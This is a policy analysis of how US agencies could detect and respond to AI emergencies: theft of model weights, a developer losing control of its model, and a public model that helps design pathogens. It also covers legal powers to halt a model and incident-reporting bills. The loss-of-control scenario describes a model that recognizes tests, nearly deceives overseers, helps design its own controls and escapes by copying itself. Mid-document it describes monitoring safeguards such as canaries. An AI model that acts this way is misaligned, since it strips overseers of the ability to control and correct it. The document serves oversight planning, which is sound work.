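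NSA gave much more practical advice, but only for national security systems. It told their owners to list the encryption they use, demand quantum-resistant products in new contracts and plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. CISA could order civilian agencies to take the same steps through a binding operational directive, and could advise hospitals and utilities on which equipment to convert first. As of December 5, there was no public sign that it had done either in response to the discoveries.

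Advice on what to convert first would be valuable, because changing encryption in a hurry can cause outages. A water utility that replaces the encryption on its pump controllers over a weekend might do itself more harm than an attacker would that month. Soghoian compared the likely rush with the computer repairs made before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

Even less is public about the center. It could measure how good each developer's unreleased models are at this kind of mathematics, and its colleagues elsewhere in NIST could judge which standards are in danger. But no public evidence shows that it ran such tests or passed the companies' warning to those colleagues. VandeHei called NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. NSA's long experience with codes makes the claim about handling a crisis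 believable, but it is doubtful that only NSA can test top models, since the center has done more than 40 evaluations.

### Who learned first and who gave the warning

The table compares the two cryptography episodes with the response to Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| | Mythos Preview | Published lattice attack | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
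| First known to have learned of it in government | Senior officials, including some at CISA and the Commerce AI center | Officials whose agency is not public | NSA and the Commerce AI center |
| Coordinated by | The National Cyber Director's office; Treasury for the banks | Anthropic, with a panel of outside cryptographers | Apparently NSA; Clayton joined in the public response |
| First public warning | Anthropic, April 7 | Anthropic, November 30 | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, December 2 |
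| CISA's known part | Briefed before the launch; got the model in June | None | Co-signed the warning |
| The center's known part | Tested the model in April | None, although NIST assessed the results | Heard from the companies |

In all three cases the government depended on companies to come forward. As the press has described it, the reporting duty that the task force is considering would cover breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around a company's safeguards. It would not have required companies to report the cryptographic weaknesses, because discovering a mathematical flaw is none of these.

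NSA's competing interests in fixing and exploiting flaws matter here too. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but he thought the process probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

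In this case NSA seems to have favored defense, since VandeHei reported that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. If companies reported such discoveries to CISA and NSA at the same time, CISA, which has no codebreaking mission, could at least argue for a warning when NSA preferred to wait.

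## Three emergency scenarios tested against the agencies' powers

In most of the 2026 cases, officials had weeks to decide what to do. If someone stole a model's weights, or a developer lost control of its model, officials might have only days.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the federal government could handle AI emergencies. It was written when the Commerce AI center was less than a year old and Biden's executive order was still in force, so its account of the government's capacity is out of date. Its three scenarios are still useful for testing the powers the agencies have in December 2026.

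### The 2024 paper

The four researchers adapted scenario analysis, a technique in which planners rehearse possible future events. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government could detect, prevent or respond to the danger, and looked for where those efforts would fail. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company has a model that makes its AI research about ten times faster. The model can recognize when it is being tested and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. They let the model run more and more of the research, including the design of its own controls, and within a few days to a few months nobody can stop it.

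In the theft scenario, a developer has paused work on a similar model until it has better safeguards. A foreign government steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without those safeguards. The government may lose control of the model or use it to attack other countries.

In the biological scenario, a company's tests show that its model has dangerous capabilities, so the company adds safeguards before publishing the weights. A few months later, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and people start using the model to design new pathogens and buy the materials without alerting the firms that screen DNA orders.

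The loss-of-control scenario depends on the most assumptions, including that AI can speed up its own development and that developers may be unable to control an agent's goals. The researchers admit that the specific takeover they describe is quite unlikely, but argue that officials should prepare anyway because experts may not agree on the danger until it is very close. This is a good reason to make simple preparations, such as keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call, but a weaker reason to take drastic steps such as nationalizing AI development, which the paper discusses as a later response.

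Wasil and colleagues proposed that the government spend the first 48 hours after detecting a loss of control halting further development of the model, securing its weights, and bringing AI and national security experts together. They expected the president and senior advisers to decide what came next. In describing those 48 hours, they did not identify a law that would let officials order the halt.

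### What has changed since 2024

The table compares the main gaps that the researchers found with the situation in December 2026.

| Stage | Gap in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers had to report formal safety test results, but not dangers that their staff noticed in other ways. | Trump has removed the reporting requirement. The center tests models from at least five developers by agreement, and developers may report control incidents voluntarily. |
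| Escalation | A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why the warning mattered. | The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president, but no public rule specifies which findings must reach it. |
| Response | The government had no formal plans for particular AI emergencies. | Officials have handled several real cases, but no plan for any of the three scenarios is public. |
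| Protecting weights | Intelligence agencies had held some workshops with developers but had no strong partnership with them. | Under NSPM-11, NSA and others are to help willing companies protect their models. |

In spring 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a national coordination plan for "frontier AI-enabled hacking" by the start of July, according to Semafor's *‘The new era is here’*. No such plan appears to be public. A plan for hacking would in any case cover only part of what the 2024 scenarios involve.

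### The national plan for major cyber incidents

The government does have a plan for a major hack. President Obama set it out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), published as the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive divides the federal response among three leads:

- The FBI, on behalf of the Justice Department, investigates. It collects evidence, identifies the attacker and looks for ways to disrupt the attack.
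- Homeland Security, through a center that is now part of CISA, helps the victim recover and looks for others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, brings together what the intelligence agencies know.

An incident counts as "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. Agencies can respond to a significant incident by forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that may include private companies. Any two agencies that regularly work on cyber policy can request one. Agencies must form one if the incident affects infrastructure where Homeland Security has found that a cyber incident could cause a regional or national catastrophe. The group coordinates the agencies but gives none of them new legal powers.

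PPD-41 also requires the first federal agency that learns of a cyber incident to notify the other relevant agencies quickly. This partly closes a gap in the October 2026 guidance, under which developers report control incidents to the Commerce AI center and NSA but not to CISA. If an AI agent came close to changing the settings at a water plant, that would probably count as a cyber incident, and the center would then have to tell CISA. PPD-41 would not require the center to report an AI agent that sent a false tip to the police.

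There is no public sign that Trump has revoked PPD-41, but the offices it names have changed a great deal. In August 2025, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the threat intelligence center redundant and announced that other parts of ODNI would absorb its core functions, saving about $10 million a year. Officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information across the government. Yet ODNI's web page *CTIIC*, still online in July 2026, named the center as the lead for intelligence support in a significant incident. An FBI agent who needed that support might not know whom to call.

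The more detailed response plan under PPD-41 is also out of date. It dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) is a draft replacement. Public comment closed on February 14, 2025, and CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The basic division of labor still works for AI-aided hacking. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that uses AI to break into networks. On November 30, CISA said it had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that the tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but did not change the techniques they used or the flaws they exploited. The main difficulty for the plan is responding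 quickly enough, because the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen login details an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

The theft scenario fits PPD-41 well, because copying the weights breaches the confidentiality of information on a company's network. The directive's definition of a cyber incident doesn't require a human attacker, but the loss-of-control scenario fits only once the model endangers a computer system, for instance by copying itself to an outside data center. The definition doesn't cover a model that is speeding up research inside the company, as its developer intended, or the publication of a model that can help make a biological weapon.

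### Stolen weights, hour by hour

Suppose a leading developer has trained a powerful model but not yet released it. On the evening of Sunday, December 6, 2026, an employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service sends the model's weights to a rented server. The files total about a terabyte, so the transfer takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

The government's best chance comes before that evening. Intelligence agencies might intercept messages about the plot, and NSA could warn the company under NSPM-11. The Commerce AI center and CISA do not spy on foreign governments, so they would learn of the plot only if another agency told them.

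At 2 a.m. on Monday, hours after the transfer finished, an engineer at the company notices an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. The company cuts off the server, suspends the accounts involved and saves its logs. No federal agency can take these steps for it. The logs may be incomplete if the employee had permission to edit them. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder advised companies to keep activity records where an AI agent can't reach them, and the same precaution works against a human insider.

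By 6 a.m. the company is sure that someone has taken the weights. It does not yet have to report the theft to CISA, but until December 11 the 2015 information-sharing law protects what it tells the government about the attack. The company could call the FBI, CISA or a contact at NSA. Under PPD-41, whichever agency it calls should tell the others.

The FBI takes the lead from about 8 a.m. Agents interview staff and ask a judge for warrants to search the employee's home and seize the rented server. If the server is in the United States and the thief has not yet copied the files elsewhere, the FBI might recover the weights. The developer can also go to court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order the seizure of stolen trade secrets without warning the thief first. If the server is abroad, neither a warrant nor a seizure order is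 much use without a foreign government's help.

CISA helps if the company asks. It might find out how the employee bypassed the security controls, but its more valuable job would be to warn other developers to look for traffic to the same server. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally defer to the victim about notifying other companies, so a developer that feared bad publicity could delay the warning. CISA could avoid this delay by sharing the server's address without naming the victim.

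By Tuesday morning, about 24 hours after the company called for help, the agencies have probably formed a coordination group. They now need to know what the thief can do with the model. If the Commerce AI center tested it with reduced safeguards, the results would show roughly what the stolen model can do. The center could brief CISA and other members of the TRAINS Taskforce. CISA could then order civilian agencies to fix the kinds of flaws the model is best at finding, and advise utilities to do the same.

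The larger decisions belong to the president. The military might try to destroy copies on foreign servers, although nobody could be sure it had found them all. The president could impose sanctions on the thief and on companies that provide computing power to run the stolen model. Jay Clayton would have an unusually large role because he is Director of National Intelligence, acting National Cyber Director and chair of the White House task force. Having one person in all three jobs could speed up coordination but could also create a bottleneck.

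If CISA's reporting rule had been in force, the company's first report would have been due at 6 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after it became sure of the theft. By then the foreign government could have been running the model for three days.

Wasil and colleagues concluded that officials should put most of their effort into preventing thefts, because nobody can take back weights once they have spread. The timeline supports that conclusion. CISA and the center could both help in the days after a theft, but mostly by limiting the damage the thief could do.

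### A model that its developer can no longer control

In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's researchers see the danger first. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, leading developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. The gap could be wider for a model the company uses only internally.

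None of the federal channels is well suited to such a warning. The center would see the model only if the company offered it for testing, and the 30-day review in the June 2026 order counts back from a planned release. The October guidance invites reports of uninstructed actions, but a model that does research ten times faster is following its instructions, so there would be nothing to report until it did something uninstructed, like switching off a monitor or copying its own weights. A worried employee could call CISA or the FBI, but whoever answered would probably expect a report of hacking or fraud.

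If the employee reaches the center instead, its acting head could alert the White House through the informal line that the Associated Press described, or go to the task force. Either way, officials would have to act on ambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the model occasionally tries to deceive people or break into its data center, but these attempts seem unmotivated, and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. After the real intrusions of 2026, Anthropic had full access to the records and still took about six weeks to conclude that its models had been reckless. Officials trying to act within 48 hours would know much less.

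The center could retest the model with the company's consent and compare it with other developers' models. It could also help the company apply the October practices. According to The Vanguard USA, these include shutting an agent down if its monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, and giving particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They also include planting "canaries", digital tripwires that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The National Law Review noted that developers should design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to stop its model, but the executives in this scenario want to keep going.

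CISA would have almost nothing to do until the model escaped the developer's systems. If the model then broke into a hospital's servers to run copies of itself, CISA could help the hospital remove the copies and warn others what to look for, but could not make the developer shut down the original.

### Who could order a halt

Several federal powers might reach the developer, and neither CISA nor the center holds any of them.

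| Power | Who holds it | Possible use in an AI emergency | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president, who can delegate it | Demand information, or direct how companies use resources such as data centers | Biden used it to require reports; no known use to stop a model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | The president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Freeze a thief's assets and ban business with companies that help | Untested as a way to stop a model |
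| Court orders | Federal judges, usually at the Justice Department's request | Authorize searches and seizures, or order someone to stop breaking the law | Common in hacking cases; untested against a training run |
| Export controls | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Bar foreign nationals from using a model | Used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Communications Act of 1934 | The president, in wartime or under threat of war | Take over or close communications facilities | Untested |

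The Defense Production Act is the most obvious candidate for ordering a halt. According to another analysis in Lawfare, however, its core powers were designed for "steel mills and tank factories" and fit AI awkwardly. The act mainly lets the president make companies produce things, not make them stop. The president might order a data center to put urgent government work first, which would displace the training run. No court has decided whether the act allows such an order when its real purpose is to stop the run.

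The government has threatened to use the act against an AI developer at least once, in early 2026, when the Pentagon raised it as a way to overcome Anthropic's limits on military use. Some experts said this use of the act would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Even so, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply a product, which is closer to the act's original purpose than ordering a company to switch one off.

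Most of the Defense Production Act is also due to expire on December 11, the same day as the information-sharing law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows that the stopgap bill moved the act's end date from September 30. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed the bill on September 2. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would renew the act for five years. If Congress let the act lapse, a president facing a loss of control the following week could not use its main powers of compulsion.

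The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions are permanent. One lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government for national defense and gives them some protection from antitrust claims. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to ease munitions shortages and delegated the authority to the head of the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A similar agreement might let rival AI developers pause together without fear of an antitrust suit. That could ease the pressure on the executives in the scenario, who keep going because they expect a competitor to do so.

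Lawyers disagree about how useful IEEPA would be. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* listed it among the most promising powers for overseeing advanced AI, along with the Defense Production Act and export controls. The first Lawfare analysis fairly quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act as ways to make companies submit models for review. These views are easier to reconcile because IEEPA's usefulness depends on the target. It deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, so it is a strong tool against a foreign government that has stolen model weights but a poor one against an American company doing research in its own data center.

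Export controls have a similar limit. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so another like it could disrupt a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers. But the laboratory's American staff could keep the model running.

A court can issue an order only if someone has broken the law or is about to, and training a powerful model is not a crime. The Justice Department would have a much stronger case once the model had entered other people's computers. In 2021 the FBI got a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of infected Microsoft email servers without asking the owners first. A judge might also let the FBI delete copies of an escaped model, if investigators could find them.

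Nationalization, the most extreme option in the 2024 paper, would probably require Congress to act. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because no law authorized it.

In practice, the government might not need an indisputable legal case. Anthropic disabled two models for everyone within hours of the June directive, although it disagreed with the decision. Most companies would probably stop and argue about the law later if the president publicly called their model a danger to the country. The legal uncertainty matters most if a company's leaders are convinced that stopping would be worse, as the executives in the scenario are.

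The center could help at this point by providing technical evidence, even though it cannot give the order. A president or a judge would want that evidence from someone other than the company and its critics. If the center's staff had already tested the model, they could provide it within hours. Otherwise they would have to test the model first.

### A public model that helps make a biological weapon

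In the biological scenario, the government could detect the danger when the developer's tests reveal it before publication, or months later, when someone defeats the safeguards and the public learns of it.

The first chance depends on the developer. In the scenario, the company's executives think the risks are overblown, so the company might have no agreement with the center. The June 2026 framework would not help because it excludes open models. An employee who disagreed with the decision to publish could contact the center directly, but the company would have no duty to wait while the center investigated.

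Once the weights are public, the center can test the model without anyone's consent. But it might learn about the new way around the safeguards from the same online forum that a would-be attacker uses. Checking the model's advice would also take longer than testing an exploit, although the Energy Department's laboratories could help.

CISA would have little role in the early response. Nobody has attacked a network, so PPD-41 does not apply, and neither would CISA's reporting rule. If an outbreak followed, CISA could help overloaded hospitals keep their computers running.

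Which other agencies took over would depend on how far events had gone. The FBI would investigate anyone trying to build a weapon, since developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the medical response to an outbreak. Intelligence agencies would look for foreign groups using the model, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that it was cutting back its biosecurity center. It said global health was outside its core mission and its National Intelligence Council already monitored the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

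The emergency powers are weakest here. Officials could ask websites to remove the weights, and most large sites would probably agree, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. IEEPA does not let the president ban "informational materials". In 2020, federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights deserve the same protection. Export rules generally do not cover software that is already public.

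The government would have a better argument before publication, because putting the weights online gives them to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to block publication with an export directive like the one it sent Anthropic. Nobody has tested such an order on an American company's open model, and the company might argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish.

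After publication, officials could help most by making the weapon harder to build. Suppose the center confirms that the model can design dangerous DNA sequences that existing screening misses. The firms that make DNA to order need to know quickly so they can update their screening, and the health department needs to know what symptoms doctors should watch for. The center could notify both the same day, but no public procedure requires it to notify either.

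## Proposals to change who detects and who responds

Lawmakers, researchers and AI executives have proposed remedies for many of these gaps, some requiring only a few extra staff and others an act of Congress. The most ambitious bill would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model, but it mentions neither the department's AI center nor CISA.

### Interviews, a hotline and inspectors

After setting out their 2024 scenarios, Wasil and colleagues recommended ways for the government to learn of dangers sooner and prepare for them. They did not estimate costs. The table lists four of their recommendations and the legal change each would probably need.

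| Proposal | Who would run it | Legal change | Gap it would narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers | The Commerce AI center or CISA | None if companies agree; a statute to compel them | **Detection.** Researchers often notice a new capability before anyone formally tests for it. |
| A hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency | CISA, Homeland Security or the FBI could add staff to an existing line | None for the hotline; a statute to protect callers | **Detection and escalation.** A worried employee would know whom to call. |
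| Resident inspectors inside companies whose models affect national security | No agency named | A statute, unless companies agree | **Detection.** Officials could learn about models that companies use only internally. |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | A new body | A presidential order, or a statute to make it more durable | **All three stages.** The office would forecast dangers, write plans and alert the president. |

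Interviews look like the best value. Talking to two researchers a month at each of five companies would mean 120 interviews a year, which a handful of staff could manage. The interviewers would ask which capabilities worried employees most, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and how seriously managers took safety. In the loss-of-control scenario, interviewers could have learned, before anyone lost control of the model, that research was moving ten times faster. But a company could offer only its most loyal employees for interviews, or stop cooperating when it had something to hide.

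Putting a trained person on CISA's existing reporting line might cost even less. Getting employees to call would be harder, because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and a dangerous experiment may be legal. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, urged Congress to pass stronger protections for AI whistleblowers.

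The idea of resident inspectors comes from nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can station inspectors at a power plant because the plant needs the commission's license to operate. AI developers need no federal license, so Congress would have to give inspectors a right of entry. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that inspectors could help even if they read only a tiny share of a company's records. An inspector who asked in February for records like those Anthropic later gathered for METR might have exposed the company's January intrusion months earlier.

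The White House task force already does part of the emergency office's job by coordinating agencies and reporting to the president. But its known leaders are senior officials with other full-time posts. The office Wasil and colleagues described would have its own specialists, who could spend their time writing plans and running drills.

### A lead agency and a national strategy

Egan and colleagues wanted the executive branch to designate the Commerce AI center as the government's lead on AI risks and to fund it accordingly. A president could make that designation by order, but seven months after their proposal, Trump instead gave NSA the leading role in classified testing.

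Their advice on CISA was more modest. They wanted AI companies to help revise the agency's incident playbooks, join regular exercises, and take part in the planned information-sharing center. None of this requires a new law, and the exercises could restore some of the personal contacts CISA lost as its staff shrank. They also recommended a formal review after each serious incident so that agencies could correct their plans.

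In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, urging the government to develop a comprehensive national strategy for AI safety and cyberdefense. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they wrote again on November 18, calling for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. Clayton could write such a strategy without Congress. The strategy could finally specify which agency contacts whom when a test reveals a serious danger, but it could not force a developer to share the test results.

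Two proposals in Congress would give the center the founding statute it lacks. Cantwell and three colleagues introduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also expand federal authority to hire AI experts. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further.

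The other is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the center's regular budget and probably a little more than its British counterpart receives. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

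The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A founding statute would prevent a president from abolishing the center or giving its main duties to another office without Congress's approval. Companies could still refuse to have their models tested, because both proposals rely on voluntary standards. But Congress could use the same statute to close one of the widest gaps in the scenarios, at almost no cost, by requiring the center to send serious findings to CISA or the health department within a day.

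### Bills to strengthen CISA

House Republicans introduced four bills on CISA and AI in November 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*:

- **The ROOT CAUSE Act** would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend changes.
- **The BRIDGE AI Act** would start a pilot program to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories.
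- **The AI INSIGHT Act** would have CISA help civilian agencies see which AI agents are running on their networks, limit what those agents can reach, and shut them off if necessary.
- **The SECURE IT Act** would write into law the role of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, as lead agency for the information technology sector.

The investigations board would be the biggest change. It could not regulate anyone, and nobody could face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Those limits might make companies more willing to talk to it. Had it existed, the board could have examined why Anthropic's and other developers' models entered outside systems, and whether their test setups shared a fault. But it could begin each investigation only after an incident and a majority vote of its members.

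The SECURE IT Act could be useful, although it looks routine. It would make CISA the permanent lead agency for the information technology sector, which would give the agency a better reason to keep in regular contact with leading AI developers. CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover those developers largely because they belong to that sector.

Two House Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, reintroduced a bill on October 8 to create an AI security task force of CISA employees. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* reported that the task force would review existing work, identify staffing gaps and brief Congress twice a year. CISA would have a year to set it up. The agency's director could probably form such a group now, so the bill's main effect would be to require it.

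None of these bills would give CISA power over developers. They would also do much less than a larger budget to replace the staff CISA has lost. In May, Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, called for restoring and expanding the agency's capabilities. Bacon said the administration had weakened CISA without realizing how much the agency contributed to cyber defense, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*.

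### What California and New York require

Two large states have moved ahead of Congress on incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

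- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people, becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

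The conditions about death and injury narrow the law considerably. In the theft scenario, a foreign spy could copy a leading model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. Most of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents probably would not have required a report either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its definition closely follows California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

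Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to send these reports to CISA or the Commerce Department's AI center. California may share a report with the federal government but does not have to. A developer could therefore obey state law in full without either federal agency learning what it reported.

### Federal reporting bills

In December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director about an attack in which hackers had used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organizations. Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human involvement. The senators asked, among other things, when Anthropic had told the director's office or any other federal agency about the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets*. If notice had been mandatory, the government would have had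 a record of the date.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous activity by the most capable models. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases.

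Moran's bill would include dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so it would cover laboratory findings that CISA's planned rule would miss, such as a model's ability to attack hundreds of water utilities. But the duty would apply only to models Commerce had designated, so a new model could remain uncovered if the department were slow or cautious.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It uses California's four kinds of incident but drops the conditions about death and injury. Developers would report these incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Every three months, large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees.

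| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Introduced | Introduced |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days | 72 hours |
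| Covers stolen weights if nobody is hurt | **No** | **Probably not** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Covers a test showing that a model can attack water utilities | **No** | **No** | **Yes**, for a designated model | **Perhaps**, in a quarterly summary |
| Requires a copy for CISA | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

The last row matters most for the response. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, but CISA would have no such right. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to people with a specific need to know. CISA could often meet that test, but someone in the Commerce Department would first have to think to share the reports with it.

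The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on reporting such incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As introduced, the bill does not delay this ban, but it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. For up to six months, developers might not have to report most incidents to either a state or the new federal office. A one-line amendment could keep the state laws in force until the federal system opens.

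### Power to halt a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that nobody clearly has today. The risk would have to be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

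In the loss-of-control scenario, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on the day the warning arrived. If the danger left no time, the order could come without advance notice, and officials would not need a finished technical assessment. The company would have to obey as soon as it received the order. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges.

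The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to put the evidence in writing and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The halt could run for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify it again. A company that disobeyed could be penalized up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

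This power would replace any other federal power, including the president's, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Commerce could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign government. But if a directive like the one in June 2026 rested substantially on a fear of imminent catastrophe, the developer could ask a court to set it aside.

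Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, praised the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The loss-of-control scenario supports this criticism because its warning signs are ambiguous until very late, and a Secretary might reasonably conclude that the danger was serious but not yet imminent.

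Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to step in sooner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued in June 2026 that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

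That delay would give testers time to examine the kind of model at the center of the loss-of-control scenario, but only Congress could impose it on every developer. Blocking a training run would also keep a dangerous model from being created and then stolen, but officials would have to judge the model before anyone could test it. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Established laboratories could indeed afford the assessments more easily than new competitors.

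### Whether testers should also be able to punish

Developers give the Commerce AI center access to their unreleased models because they expect useful advice in return. If the same testers could fine a company or stop its next training run, the company's lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law required, as late as the law allowed. Officials would then learn about fewer dangers, even though they had more power to act on them.

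Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. It removes identifying details and cannot punish anyone.

The evidence from AI is mixed. The center's parent department imposed export controls in June 2026, but the center was reportedly still testing frontier models as usual in July. This suggests that the threat of punishment does not quickly end voluntary access, although a month is a short time and companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration.

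The strongest reply to the worry about losing voluntary access is that it already fails when the stakes are high. Egan and colleagues expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness. The executives in the loss-of-control scenario would not offer their model for testing when a bad result could make them lose their lead, and the developer in the biological scenario might never have signed an agreement. Egan and colleagues therefore wanted the White House science office and the center to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary methods proved inadequate. The office and the center could write this plan under existing law but would probably need a new law to use it.

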